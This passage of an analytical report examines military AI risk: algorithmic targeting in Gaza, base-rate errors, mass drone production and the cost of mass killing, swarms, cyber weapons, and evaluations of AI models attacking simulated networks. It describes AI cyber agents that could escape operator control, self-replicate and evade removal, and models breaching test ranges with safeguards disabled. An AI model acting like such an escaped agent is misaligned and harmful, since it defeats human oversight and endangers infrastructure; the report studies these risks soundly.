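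To locate marked people, officers put their names into tracking programs. One, which they called "Where's Daddy?", followed a person's phone and alerted an officer when the person entered the family home, which the air force could then bomb. Homes were convenient because the army could link nearly everyone in Gaza to one. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

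Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. remembered the limit falling to five and then rising again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill some senior commanders. Three officers said it usually attacked junior targets with unguided bombs to save the expensive ones. The unguided bombs often destroyed the whole house.

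Estimates of how many people were nearby could also be wrong. Human Rights Watch describes another Israeli tool, which divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used the locations of more than a million phones to estimate how many residents had left each one. After the power cuts, many people could not charge their phones, so a block full of people might have looked empty. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

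The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) reject the central claims. In an account last updated in October 2026, they call Lavender a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence. They deny that Lavender is a list of people eligible for attack or that their tools can select targets. Under their procedures, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected civilian harm in that case.

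These accounts differ on what the rules were and on whether officers followed them. Human Rights Watch found some evidence independent of the six officers. In a presentation in February 2023, before the war, the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. He spoke of ranking the results and setting a threshold, though he insisted that people made the decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, which is hard to reconcile with Lavender being only a database. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military had a tool with the functions the officers attributed to "Where's Daddy?", but it could not document when or where the military had used any of these tools.

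The officers' accounts are not fully consistent either. The army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's results about two weeks into the war, yet one officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another said the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked only some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, Lavender's unchecked results may have led to fewer deaths than the figure of 37,000 suggests.

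Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, acknowledges that nobody can settle the facts without access to the systems, but argues that the number of strikes makes thorough human analysis of every target unlikely. The evidence indicates that a scoring tool exists and that, at least for a time, reviews were very brief. How many people the army killed because of a Lavender score remains unknown.

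### Face recognition on drones

Unlike a phone, a face always stays with the same person. Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for stored photographs. A drone that could do this reliably could confirm a target without relying on a phone.

Armies already have access to such software. The American company Clearview AI offered Ukraine a system that it says is built on 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues think its likely uses include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints, but say its reliability is unclear. The Turkish state broadcaster TRT World reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used custom-built face recognition to match photographs against Lavender's data. It also reports that small Israeli drones have fired on people at close range.

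Even together, those two reports do not show that a drone has recognized a face and fired. There is no well-documented public case of a weapon that identified a particular person by face and attacked without a human decision. This is only weakly reassuring, because the camera, the software and the armed drone all exist, and combining them requires no scientific advance.

Accuracy would be the larger obstacle. A border gate compares one well-lit face with one passport photograph, but a drone sees people from above, in shadow, in hats and masks, and has to reject everyone who is not the target. If, for illustration, it wrongly matched one face in 10,000 and scanned 50,000 people while searching a city, it would pick out about five wrong people as well as the target. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* adds that face recognition has shown higher error rates for women and people of color. It also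 warns of weapons that select people by apparent ethnicity or religious dress. A crude classifier would be good enough for an attacker who wants to kill members of a group and does not mind mistakes.

### The base-rate problem

SKYNET's 99,000 false alarms and the drone's five wrong matches have the same cause. When real targets are rare, a small error rate applied to everyone else can produce more false positives than there are real targets. Statisticians call the share of real targets in the population the base rate. The table shows two invented cases, one with a population about the size of Gaza's and the other with the population of the world.

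| | One territory | The world |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 2 million | 8 billion |
| Real targets | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of real targets that the software catches | 90% | 99% |
| Share of everyone else that it wrongly marks | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real targets marked | 27,000 | 99,000 |
| Innocent people marked | 19,700 | about 8 million |
| Total marked | 46,700 | about 8.1 million |
| Share of those marked who are innocent | 42% | almost 99% |

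The worldwide software's error rates are a tenth of those in the territory, both for missing targets and for marking innocent people. Yet almost everyone it marks is innocent, because only one person in 80,000 is a target, compared with one in 67 in the territory.

The 1 percent in the table's first column is the share of *innocent* people whom the software marks, not an estimate of Lavender's errors. Lavender's reported 10 percent is the share of *marked* people who were marked by mistake. If Lavender marked 37,000 people and a tenth of them were mistakes, it falsely marked 3,700, or about one innocent resident in 600. The same rate across the world's population would falsely mark 13 million people. The 10 percent figure also comes from a single check at one threshold, and the error rate would normally rise when officers lowered the threshold to get more names.

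Targeting people whose identities are already known avoids most of this problem. Someone who wants to kill 500 particular people, whether generals or political opponents, does not need to search 8 billion for suspicious behavior. The base rate matters again only when a camera or phone tracker has to pick those 500 out of a crowd. The calculation is therefore an argument against using software to discover enemies across the whole world, but it is much less reassuring for people already on a list.

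### What better AI could fix

Better software could reduce the errors. The false positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 730,000 for nine out of ten people marked in the worldwide case to be real targets. SKYNET's best reported rate was nearly 60 times that.

Combining different kinds of evidence is one way to mark fewer innocent people. If a second test also caught 99 percent of targets and wrongly marked one innocent person in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, both tests would wrongly mark only about 8,000 people worldwide. Innocent people would make up less than 8 percent of those marked by both tests, down from almost 99 percent with the first test alone. Sylvia recommends a similar check on a smaller scale, comparing a model's identification with phone signals or human sources.

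In practice, the mistakes are often related. Zaidan's travel, calls and contacts all looked suspicious because of his job. A third or fourth source of metadata would probably have made him look suspicious too.

A system that could read the evidence and consider other explanations would help more. The officers using Lavender skipped the old files because each one took an analyst too long. Current AI models can read thousands of documents about a person and could look for signs that a phone had passed to a brother, or that a frequent visitor to militants was a reporter. That would make careful review fast enough to do for everyone on a list. But the army would still have to choose careful review, and under pressure for more targets it might use the time saved to process more names.

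More data would help too, but nobody has equally good data on everybody. Sylvia describes Israel's intelligence network in Gaza as among the densest in any modern conflict, built through decades of surveillance of a small territory. A global system would have detailed records on some populations and almost nothing on others, and it would be least reliable for the populations with the fewest records.

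### What it could not fix

Some of Lavender's errors came from the definition of a Hamas operative rather than from miscalculation. One of the officers asked whether a person who helps Hamas without drawing a salary is an operative, and whether a former member is. More computing power would not settle those questions. The Israeli military's rules permit attacks on members of an organized armed group and on people who directly participate in hostilities, but someone has to decide where a police officer or a civil defense worker fits. A better model would apply the chosen definition more consistently, even if the definition were bad.

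The same difficulty affects the training examples. An officer who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained to label such employees as militants will also flag people like them, and it will make this error more often as it gets better at reproducing the labels. Testing will not reveal the problem if the test labels come from the same source.

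Human Rights Watch identifies a related weakness in the method the Unit 8200 officer described, known as positive-unlabeled learning. The programmers give the model examples of suspected militants and leave everyone else unlabeled. The model therefore has no confirmed civilians to learn from, and cannot easily distinguish traits of militants from traits of, for example, men who live in crowded districts and have large families.

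Checking the results of strikes could correct some of these labels. But the officers said the army stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants, and Sylvia found no sign that it was learning from its strikes. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, lists the lack of such assessments among the concerns about Israel's systems. Without them, an army may never find out that it killed the wrong man, and may leave him in its records as a confirmed militant.

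People also change their behavior once they suspect what the software flags. Militants can stop carrying phones, swap them with relatives or copy the habits of civilians, much as North Vietnamese troops fooled the sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. They can also plant false information. *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that deception and misinformation campaigns spoil the public data that military AI models use. War also makes many civilians look more suspicious. As they flee the bombing, they lose their phones and borrow new ones, so they often change address and device, which are two of the features in the Unit 8200 commander's book.

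## Missiles, drones and swarms: reach, numbers and cost

Weapons that can reach any country are expensive and usually far too destructive for killing one person, while those cheap and precise enough for that can fly only a few tens of kilometers. A global automated targeting system would therefore need several kinds of weapon and a way to get the short-range ones near their targets.

### Range, price and number

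The figures in this table are approximate and describe typical weapons in 2025 and 2026.

| Weapon | Range | Price of one | Numbers | Dependence on a data link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | Over 5,500 km | Tens of millions of dollars | Hundreds in the largest arsenals | None after launch |
| Cruise missile | 1,000 to 2,500 km | Often $1 million or more | Hundreds to a few thousand a year | Low |
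| Long-range attack drone | 1,000 to 2,000 km | Tens of thousands of dollars | Tens of thousands a year or more | Low against fixed targets |
| Small piloted drone | Up to about 40 km | About $500 | Millions a year | High |
| Ground robot | A few km to a few tens of km | Often $10,000 or more | Thousands a year | High |

An intercontinental missile carries a nuclear warhead, which rules it out for selective killing. A cruise missile can hit one building, but few countries could afford to use one on each of several thousand people. Long-range drones such as Iran's Shahed are a cheaper way to do a similar job, flying a preset route to fixed coordinates. Ukraine launched an average of 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and was aiming for 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Missiles and drones are also becoming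 harder to tell apart. Russia now flies jet-powered Shaheds, and Militarnyi reports that it plans to build 10,000 of a new missile, the Dan-T, in 2027.

The small drones that do most of the killing in Ukraine are called FPVs, for "first-person view," because the pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, says they usually fly for only about 15 minutes, and that a human pilots most of them over a radio link or fiber-optic cable, though software may take over for the last part of the flight. Armies still want a person in control mainly because drones struggle to tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy.

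Ground robots are the least suited to a worldwide system because they are slow and get stuck. Armies use them mainly to carry supplies and wounded soldiers, although a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions in December 2024 using only ground robots and flying drones.

A short-range weapon can strike far away if someone first carries it close to the target. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones, hidden in trucks, to attack Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front. The drones were a small part of the preparation, which took more than 18 months, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky.

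### Production has outrun the forecasts

In 2019 the defense publisher Janes estimated that armed forces worldwide would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, used that forecast to argue that industry would struggle to produce enough autonomous weapons for a global catastrophe.

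The Janes forecast was far too low. At 300 a day, Ukraine uses 2,000 long-range drones in about a week. Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones of all kinds a year and wanted to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). At 10 million a year, Ukrainian factories make 2,000 drones in less than two hours. Janes was probably counting large, reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper, so the long-range drones are the fairer comparison.

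Two other sources support the rough size of Zelensky's figure. *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) puts the year's output of FPVs alone at 8 to 9 million. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, which is an increase of about 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the headline. All these numbers come from Ukrainians with a reason to sound strong, and none has been audited.

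Figures for other countries are rougher. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that Russia and Ukraine were each making about 4 million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year and hoped to buy at least a million over the next two to three years. China's figure is an estimate of capacity, and its actual military output is not public. Chinese factories dominate the consumer drone market and supply many of the motors, batteries and other parts in Russian and Ukrainian drones, so China could probably expand production faster than any other country. It could also slow production elsewhere by withholding parts.

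Maas and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that people bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020, that forecasters expected 9.6 million by 2030, and that catastrophic attacks might become possible if all the factories making them switched to autonomous weapons. Ukraine's FPV output in 2026 is already close to the 2030 forecast for the global consumer market. However, an FPV with a pilot is not an autonomous weapon. Ten million of them would need many trained pilots, because each pilot can usually fly only one at a time.

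### What mass killing would cost

Two researchers have published estimates of what it would cost to kill very large numbers of people with small autonomous drones. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), starts with the most extreme case, one drone for every person alive. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and prices a small camera drone at $30, for a total of $300 billion, assuming that every drone works and delivery is free. Turchin thinks a superpower would pay at most about $100 billion for a single weapon, so the price per drone would have to fall to $10.

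He expects mass production to bring it down that far. Using a standard model of manufacturing costs, he calculates that making 1,000 times as many drones would cut the cost of each one to a seventh, equivalent to an 18 percent fall every time production doubles. Starting from a bulk price just under $10, he gets about $1.30.

Ukraine's experience gives reason to doubt this. By the same formula, a tenfold rise in output should nearly halve the price. Ukraine once pledged to make one million drones a year and now makes about ten million, yet an FPV still costs roughly $500, about what it cost near the start of the expansion. Manufacturers have probably spent much of the savings on better components. A $30 toy was also a poor starting point, because a drone used in war needs more range and better electronics.

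Even so, Turchin does not expect drones alone to kill everyone. He thinks that would require human-level AI to be delayed, manufacturing to be very cheap, defenses to lag behind, and armed forces to build swarms to attack civilians. He puts the probability at 1 percent, though he did not calculate it. The first condition looks less likely to hold now than it did in 2018, since AI has advanced very quickly. He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilization in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

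Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, considers a smaller attack in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He assumes that each drone costs $100 and that half of them fail, so killing 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones, or $20 million. Doubling this to allow for delivery gives $40 million, or $400 per death. The $40 million total is less than the $48.5 million that Maas and colleagues quote for one Minuteman III missile with its warheads. They describe Aguirre's figure as 100,000 casualties, but he is counting deaths.

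Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026) compares the $400 estimate with the war in Ukraine, where it finds that drones kill a Russian soldier for about $1,000. The charity, which advises donors, considers this close to $400. But the $1,000 figure comes from piloted drones attacking soldiers near the front, so it does not test Aguirre's assumption about delivery. A critic quoted in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* argues that people would take shelter and defend themselves, so fewer would die than Aguirre expects.

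The results depend heavily on the size of the attack. The next table leaves out delivery and assumes that drones cost $500 each, that a quarter reach their targets, and that each of those kills one person. The arrival rate is in line with Choussat's remark that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets.

| People killed | Drones needed | Cost of the drones | Time to make them at Ukraine's 2026 rate |
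|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 400,000 | $200 million | Two weeks |
| 1 million | 4 million | $2 billion | Five months |
| Everyone (8.2 billion) | 33 billion | $16 trillion | 3,300 years |

Killing everyone with drones like these is infeasible because it would cost several times what all the world's governments spend on their armed forces in a year. But a global catastrophe, as defined here, requires only a million deaths across several regions, and a medium-sized country could now make enough drones for that in less than a year. The argument about production was the most concrete part of Maas and colleagues' case, but it now gives their conclusion little support.

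They also argue that states have more cost-effective ways to kill on this scale. They quote a 1969 United Nations study that put the cost of a civilian casualty at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear ones and far less with biological ones, and infer that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. They warn that the study is out of date, and adjusting for inflation weakens the inference further, because $800 in 1969 is worth about $7,000 today. Even so, the states most able to build millions of killer drones mostly have nuclear weapons already, and gain little from a second way to destroy a city.

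The difficulty of delivering the drones is now the best reason to doubt the scenario. Turchin calculates that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tons, and that only large cargo ships could carry them. Someone would then have to spread them over many cities in several regions without anyone noticing. Ukraine needed more than 18 months to prepare an attack with 117 drones, so a secret operation with 4 million looks close to impossible. In an open war between major powers, secrecy would matter less, but each side would be shooting at the other's ships and aircraft.

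Delivery is a much smaller obstacle for a government attacking its own population, since it already controls the roads and airspace. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the cases that researchers have neglected. They conclude that drones alone are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. This still seems right because of the delivery problem, but it is less certain than it was in 2023.

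### What coordination adds

Drones form a swarm when they exchange information and divide up the work, not merely when many of them fly at once. Suppose that 100 drones each pick one of 100 targets at random. Some will pick the same target, and on average they will miss about 37. If the drones share their choices, they will cover all 100. Without communication, it would take about 300 drones to cut the average number of misses to five, so coordination here is worth about as much as tripling the force.

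Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described larger advantages of swarms to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. A swarm could attack from several directions at once, repair its own communications network and react to the enemy faster than human staffs can. Armies are divided into squads, companies and battalions because no commander can give individual orders to 10,000 soldiers, but software might be able to do so for as many drones. The Nation (2024) cites an earlier report in which Scharre imagined the machines "voting" on how to attack.

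Public demonstrations have been much smaller. In a 2016 American trial, three fighter jets released 103 unarmed Perdix drones, which made collective decisions and adjusted their formation. Israel used a swarm in Gaza in May 2021 to locate, identify and strike targets, according to Maas and colleagues. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used swarm software more than 100 times, typically with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight. Chinese light shows have flown more than 10,000 drones at once, but these follow choreography that people wrote in advance and do not face jamming.

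When Scharre spoke, most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled and did not cooperate with one another. Britain has since signed an agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI swarms, which suggests that the technology is still maturing.

Even uncoordinated weapons can do great damage. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* describes a September 2019 attack in which 18 drones and seven cruise missiles halved Saudi Arabia's oil and gas output, probably without communicating with one another. By late August 2026, after months of Ukrainian strikes, Russia was producing about 80,000 tons of gasoline a day, while demand was 115,000. But coordination matters more against people, who, unlike refineries, can move or hide.

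### *Slaughterbots* and the argument over defenses

The best-known depiction of drones hunting people is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released in November 2017 to promote a ban on autonomous weapons. In the film, palm-sized drones use face recognition to kill politicians and student activists, and a salesman claims that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city.

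Scharre called the film *Slaughterbots* science fiction in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), and objected mainly that it ignored defenses. He later told Breaking Defense that jamming, microwaves, nets, bullets and other drones all work against small drones, and that a growing threat would attract more investment in stopping it.

Russell, Aguirre, Max Tegmark and Ariel Conn replied in January 2018. In extracts reproduced in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), they doubt that governments could quickly develop cheap defenses for wide areas. They cite the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. The British had every reason to improve their defenses, but after 40,000 bomber sorties their countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective.

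The Blitz is a selective example. In 1944 Germany attacked Britain with the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that resembles a modern long-range drone more closely than a bomber does. Defenders can learn quickly when the weapon is predictable. Better radar and shells took British coastal guns from destroying about 17 percent of the V-1s that entered their zone to 74 percent within weeks.

Recent interception rates also support Scharre's view, at least for long-range drones. During 2025 Ukraine's air force usually reported shooting down or jamming 80 to 90 percent of the long-range drones Russia launched. Many of the drones launched were decoys, and the air force was assessing its own performance. Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop. A *Financial Times* analysis found that Ukraine's interception rate for them fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September.

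A high interception rate still lets many weapons through if the attacker launches enough. If Russia stopped 90 percent of Ukraine's drones, 30 a day would get through at the August 2026 launch rate, and 100 a day at the rate Ukraine wants.

Cost used to favor the attacker, as when the United States spent millions of dollars to shoot down Shaheds that cost a small fraction of that. Powers reports that a Ukrainian interceptor drone costs less than $2,000, which reverses the advantage against Shaheds but does not help much against a $500 first-person-view (FPV) drone. Choussat argues that small autonomous drones will be harder to stop than today's, partly because jamming works best on drones that depend on outside signals. He also argues that no city could protect everyone from them. He is probably right about cities, though he says less about what defenders might develop in the same period.

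In his last contribution to the exchange, Scharre accepted that drone attacks would grow and eventually involve swarms. Armed groups had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria. But he doubted that such groups could mount attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. Russell told Breaking Defense that mass production was the real barrier. States now mass-produce piloted drones, but terrorist groups do not.

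### Golden Dome and the speed of missiles

Armed forces automate firing against missiles, even when they would prefer not to, because people have too little time to respond. Navies adopted the Phalanx gun for this reason, and since the 1980s many countries have also given larger air defenses an automatic mode. These systems sometimes make mistakes, as in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq.

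Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, would extend this logic to the whole United States. Plans include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning, a phase that lasts about three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile. Satellites must detect the launch and work out the missile's path, and the interceptor needs time to reach it. That may leave well under a minute for a decision, too little time to wake the president or hold a proper conference call.

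People could still decide in advance when the system may fire. A warship's crew can switch on the automatic mode when it expects an attack and turn it off afterward. But a surprise missile launch could come at any time, so a shield against one would have to stay in automatic mode permanently or rely on an officer to approve firing almost instantly. Either way, there would be little time to determine whether a rising rocket is carrying a warhead or a satellite.

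Golden Dome would combine worldwide sensors with weapons that software may have to fire, which no drone force in Ukraine does. But it would attack missiles rather than people, and its orbital interceptors could not be used to find anyone in a city.

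## Digital weapons as part of the system and as a way into it

A digital weapon is software built to damage, disable or take over an opponent's computers and whatever those computers control. It avoids the delivery problem that makes mass drone attacks difficult, because the machines that do the damage are already in the target country. A global automated targeting system could use digital weapons alongside its missiles and drones, and an opponent could use digital weapons against the system.

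### Sabotage, support and takeover

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known digital weapon to do physical damage by itself. The United States and Israel almost certainly built it to slow Iran's nuclear program, though neither has admitted it. It changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings, and probably destroyed about 1,000 of them. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so Stuxnet had to get in on a removable drive. It also spread to roughly 100,000 other computers but did little harm, because its developers had programmed it to act only on one arrangement of equipment. Like the Harpy, Stuxnet carried a description of its target and attacked when it found a match.

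Hackers can also support a physical attack. In January 2024, Ukraine's security service said that Russia had hacked surveillance cameras in Kyiv to observe air defenses and help aim missiles. A hacked phone can also reveal its owner's position. Hackers can cut communications too. About an hour before the invasion of February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

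Taking over an opponent's weapons would be more ambitious. Iran claimed to have captured an American RQ-170 spy drone this way in 2011, while American officials blamed a malfunction. There is no well-documented case of a government hacking into an enemy's missile battery or warplane and firing its weapons.

### How software differs from a missile

Unlike a missile, which an army can fire only once, software can copy itself. The programs WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, were each only a few hundred kilobytes. Together they did more than $14 billion in damage, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025). Russian military hackers aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but within hours it was disrupting a Danish shipping line and even Russian companies.

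Satellites can show within minutes where a ballistic missile came from, but the American and British governments took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack. A government that wanted to retaliate immediately against a cyberattack like that might have to guess who the attacker was.

Software also has drawbacks as a weapon. A commander can store a missile for years and expect it to work, but a digital weapon may depend on a flaw that the next update removes. Using it can reveal the flaw to defenders and hand the code to other attackers. Both of the 2017 programs used a tool that the NSA had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had published.

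### Military AI cyber agents

Stuxnet and NotPetya followed instructions that people had written in advance. Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, expect governments to build military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out whole cyber operations without human help. They argue that such agents would be dangerous even without superintelligence. By 2025, AI tools could do much of the work at nearly every stage of a cyberattack. The least developed part was a program that could reliably plan the operation and direct the other tools, and Dubber and Lazar thought developers could build one mainly by combining existing technology. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a review from Lazar's own research group, concludes that rules aimed only at training the most advanced models might miss such a weapon entirely.

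Governments have reasons to want autonomous cyber agents. An agent that could cut off a rival's electricity, water or fuel would be useful for coercion. A small country that cannot afford nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand," an agent that would retaliate even if an attack had destroyed the government. Dubber and Lazar fear that competition would lead countries to deploy agents before testing them properly, though they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one.

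An armed robot that escapes its operators' control eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, so Dubber and Lazar compare the result to an industrial accident. An escaped cyber agent could copy itself to other computers. It could also divide its model among many machines and replace any part that defenders removed.

One objection is that autonomous agents are too brittle for this. Dubber and Lazar answer that computers exchange data in well-defined formats, which are easier to interpret than a blurry camera image, and that even the simple programs of 2017 spread around the world. Another objection is that defenders would notice such large files being moved. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without being promptly detected.

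That reply deals with copying a model but not with running it. A stolen file can sit unnoticed on a disk, but running a large model takes expensive chips and a lot of power, and the owner of the chips may notice. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that a model spread over distant machines would be slow and unreliable, though they expect engineers to solve this within a few years. Their case that agents will be able to attack without human help is therefore stronger than their case that nobody could get rid of one.

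The likely death toll is also uncertain. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the lower end of what counts as a catastrophe, so an event could meet their standard with far fewer than a million deaths. No known cyberattack has killed close to that many people. Losing power and water for months in several countries might kill that many, but repair crews would be working to restore both.

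### A virus that spreads through robots

In an earlier scenario, from Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, a computer virus turns machines directly against people. The virus has narrow AI, meaning AI that is very good at a few tasks. It could adapt to many kinds of hardware and write convincing e-mails to trick people into installing it. Someone might build it to damage one country's infrastructure and then lose control of it. The virus might send self-driving cars after pedestrians, make factories release toxic chemicals, or take over military robots. The danger would grow with the number of machines it could reach and the harm each could do.

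Turchin and Denkenberger think a virus that affected only one of these areas would not cause human extinction. Extinction would probably take many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost every computer and was deliberately programmed for maximum damage. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare, and people could switch off the most vulnerable machines.

These limits are only partly reassuring, because a global catastrophe as defined here requires far fewer deaths than extinction. However, most of the machines in the scenario are poor weapons. Ukraine makes millions of small drones, but soldiers have to attach the explosives, and most of the drones still need a pilot. A virus that infected a warehouse of these drones would mainly deprive Ukraine of them. The scenario becomes more plausible if armies store large numbers of armed drones that can launch and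 choose targets without a crew.

### What current models can do

AI has improved quickly at planning and running a whole operation, the ability that Dubber and Lazar considered weakest in 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on simulated computer networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

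AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title compromised it in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 such runs.

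Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use for hacking. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without breaking through the outer ones. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, had no real users, and ran without one of Windows' security features. The result is strong evidence that these models can get through a well-built office network on their own once they have initial access, but much weaker evidence that they could take over a missile battery.

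Tests on real software and hardware also show large gains. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

Criminals have been slower to use these abilities than the tests might suggest. In September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) quotes the agency in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* as saying that none of the weaknesses involved were new. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, Britain faces AI-powered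 attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Governments will not keep such abilities to themselves for long. In 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. It later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

### How secure the weapons are

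Missiles, aircraft and warships depend on software, and American auditors have found much of it badly protected. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the main public evidence, reports that Pentagon testers routinely found critical weaknesses between 2012 and 2017 in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined. OODA Loop (2018) recounts a case from the audit in which two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. The people responsible for a system often did not realize that testers had hacked it. According to IEEE-USA InSight, program officials believed their weapons were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

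Lygaas mentions one weapon in the audit that kept out remote intruders, though not insiders. The audit is eight years old and the Pentagon has since tightened its rules, but outsiders have little recent evidence on whether its weapons are safer. According to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), the GAO warned in a 2026 audit that staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, could let weapons reach the armed forces with undocumented shortfalls. DOT&E had too little data to judge how well US Cyber Command's network of cyber tools would withstand an attack.

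The simplest way to protect a weapon from digital attack is to keep it off the internet. Stuxnet showed that a determined attacker can get past this isolation, but that attack took long preparation and a way to carry the software inside. Isolation also conflicts with the connections that a kill web needs.

Encryption lets a weapon reject orders from anyone who lacks the right key. This stops an outsider from sending false commands by radio, but it doesn't stop an intruder who controls the command post that holds the key. Manual steps are harder to bypass from a distance. A hacker cannot load a gun or attach a drone's explosive, though false information might persuade a soldier to do it. Each time an army automates one of these steps, it removes a barrier to remote attack.

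Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program is free of certain faults, a method called formal verification. DARPA tried this on an unmanned helicopter called Little Bird. Hackers could easily have taken over its original software, so engineers rebuilt the most important parts, partly around seL4, an operating-system core with a machine-checked proof. In 2015 DARPA gave a team of hackers six weeks and access to part of the onboard computer, but they could not reach the flight controls.

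The original proof of seL4 took 20 person-years, which is why few weapons have anything like it. AI is greatly reducing the work such proofs require. Formal verification may be the best long-term defense, because a correct proof rules out a whole class of faults, however skilled the attacker is.

However, a proof covers only the stated property. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error would not stop an intruder with a stolen password, because the program would still accept commands from anyone who logs in correctly. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

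### Does joining weapons make a break-in worse?

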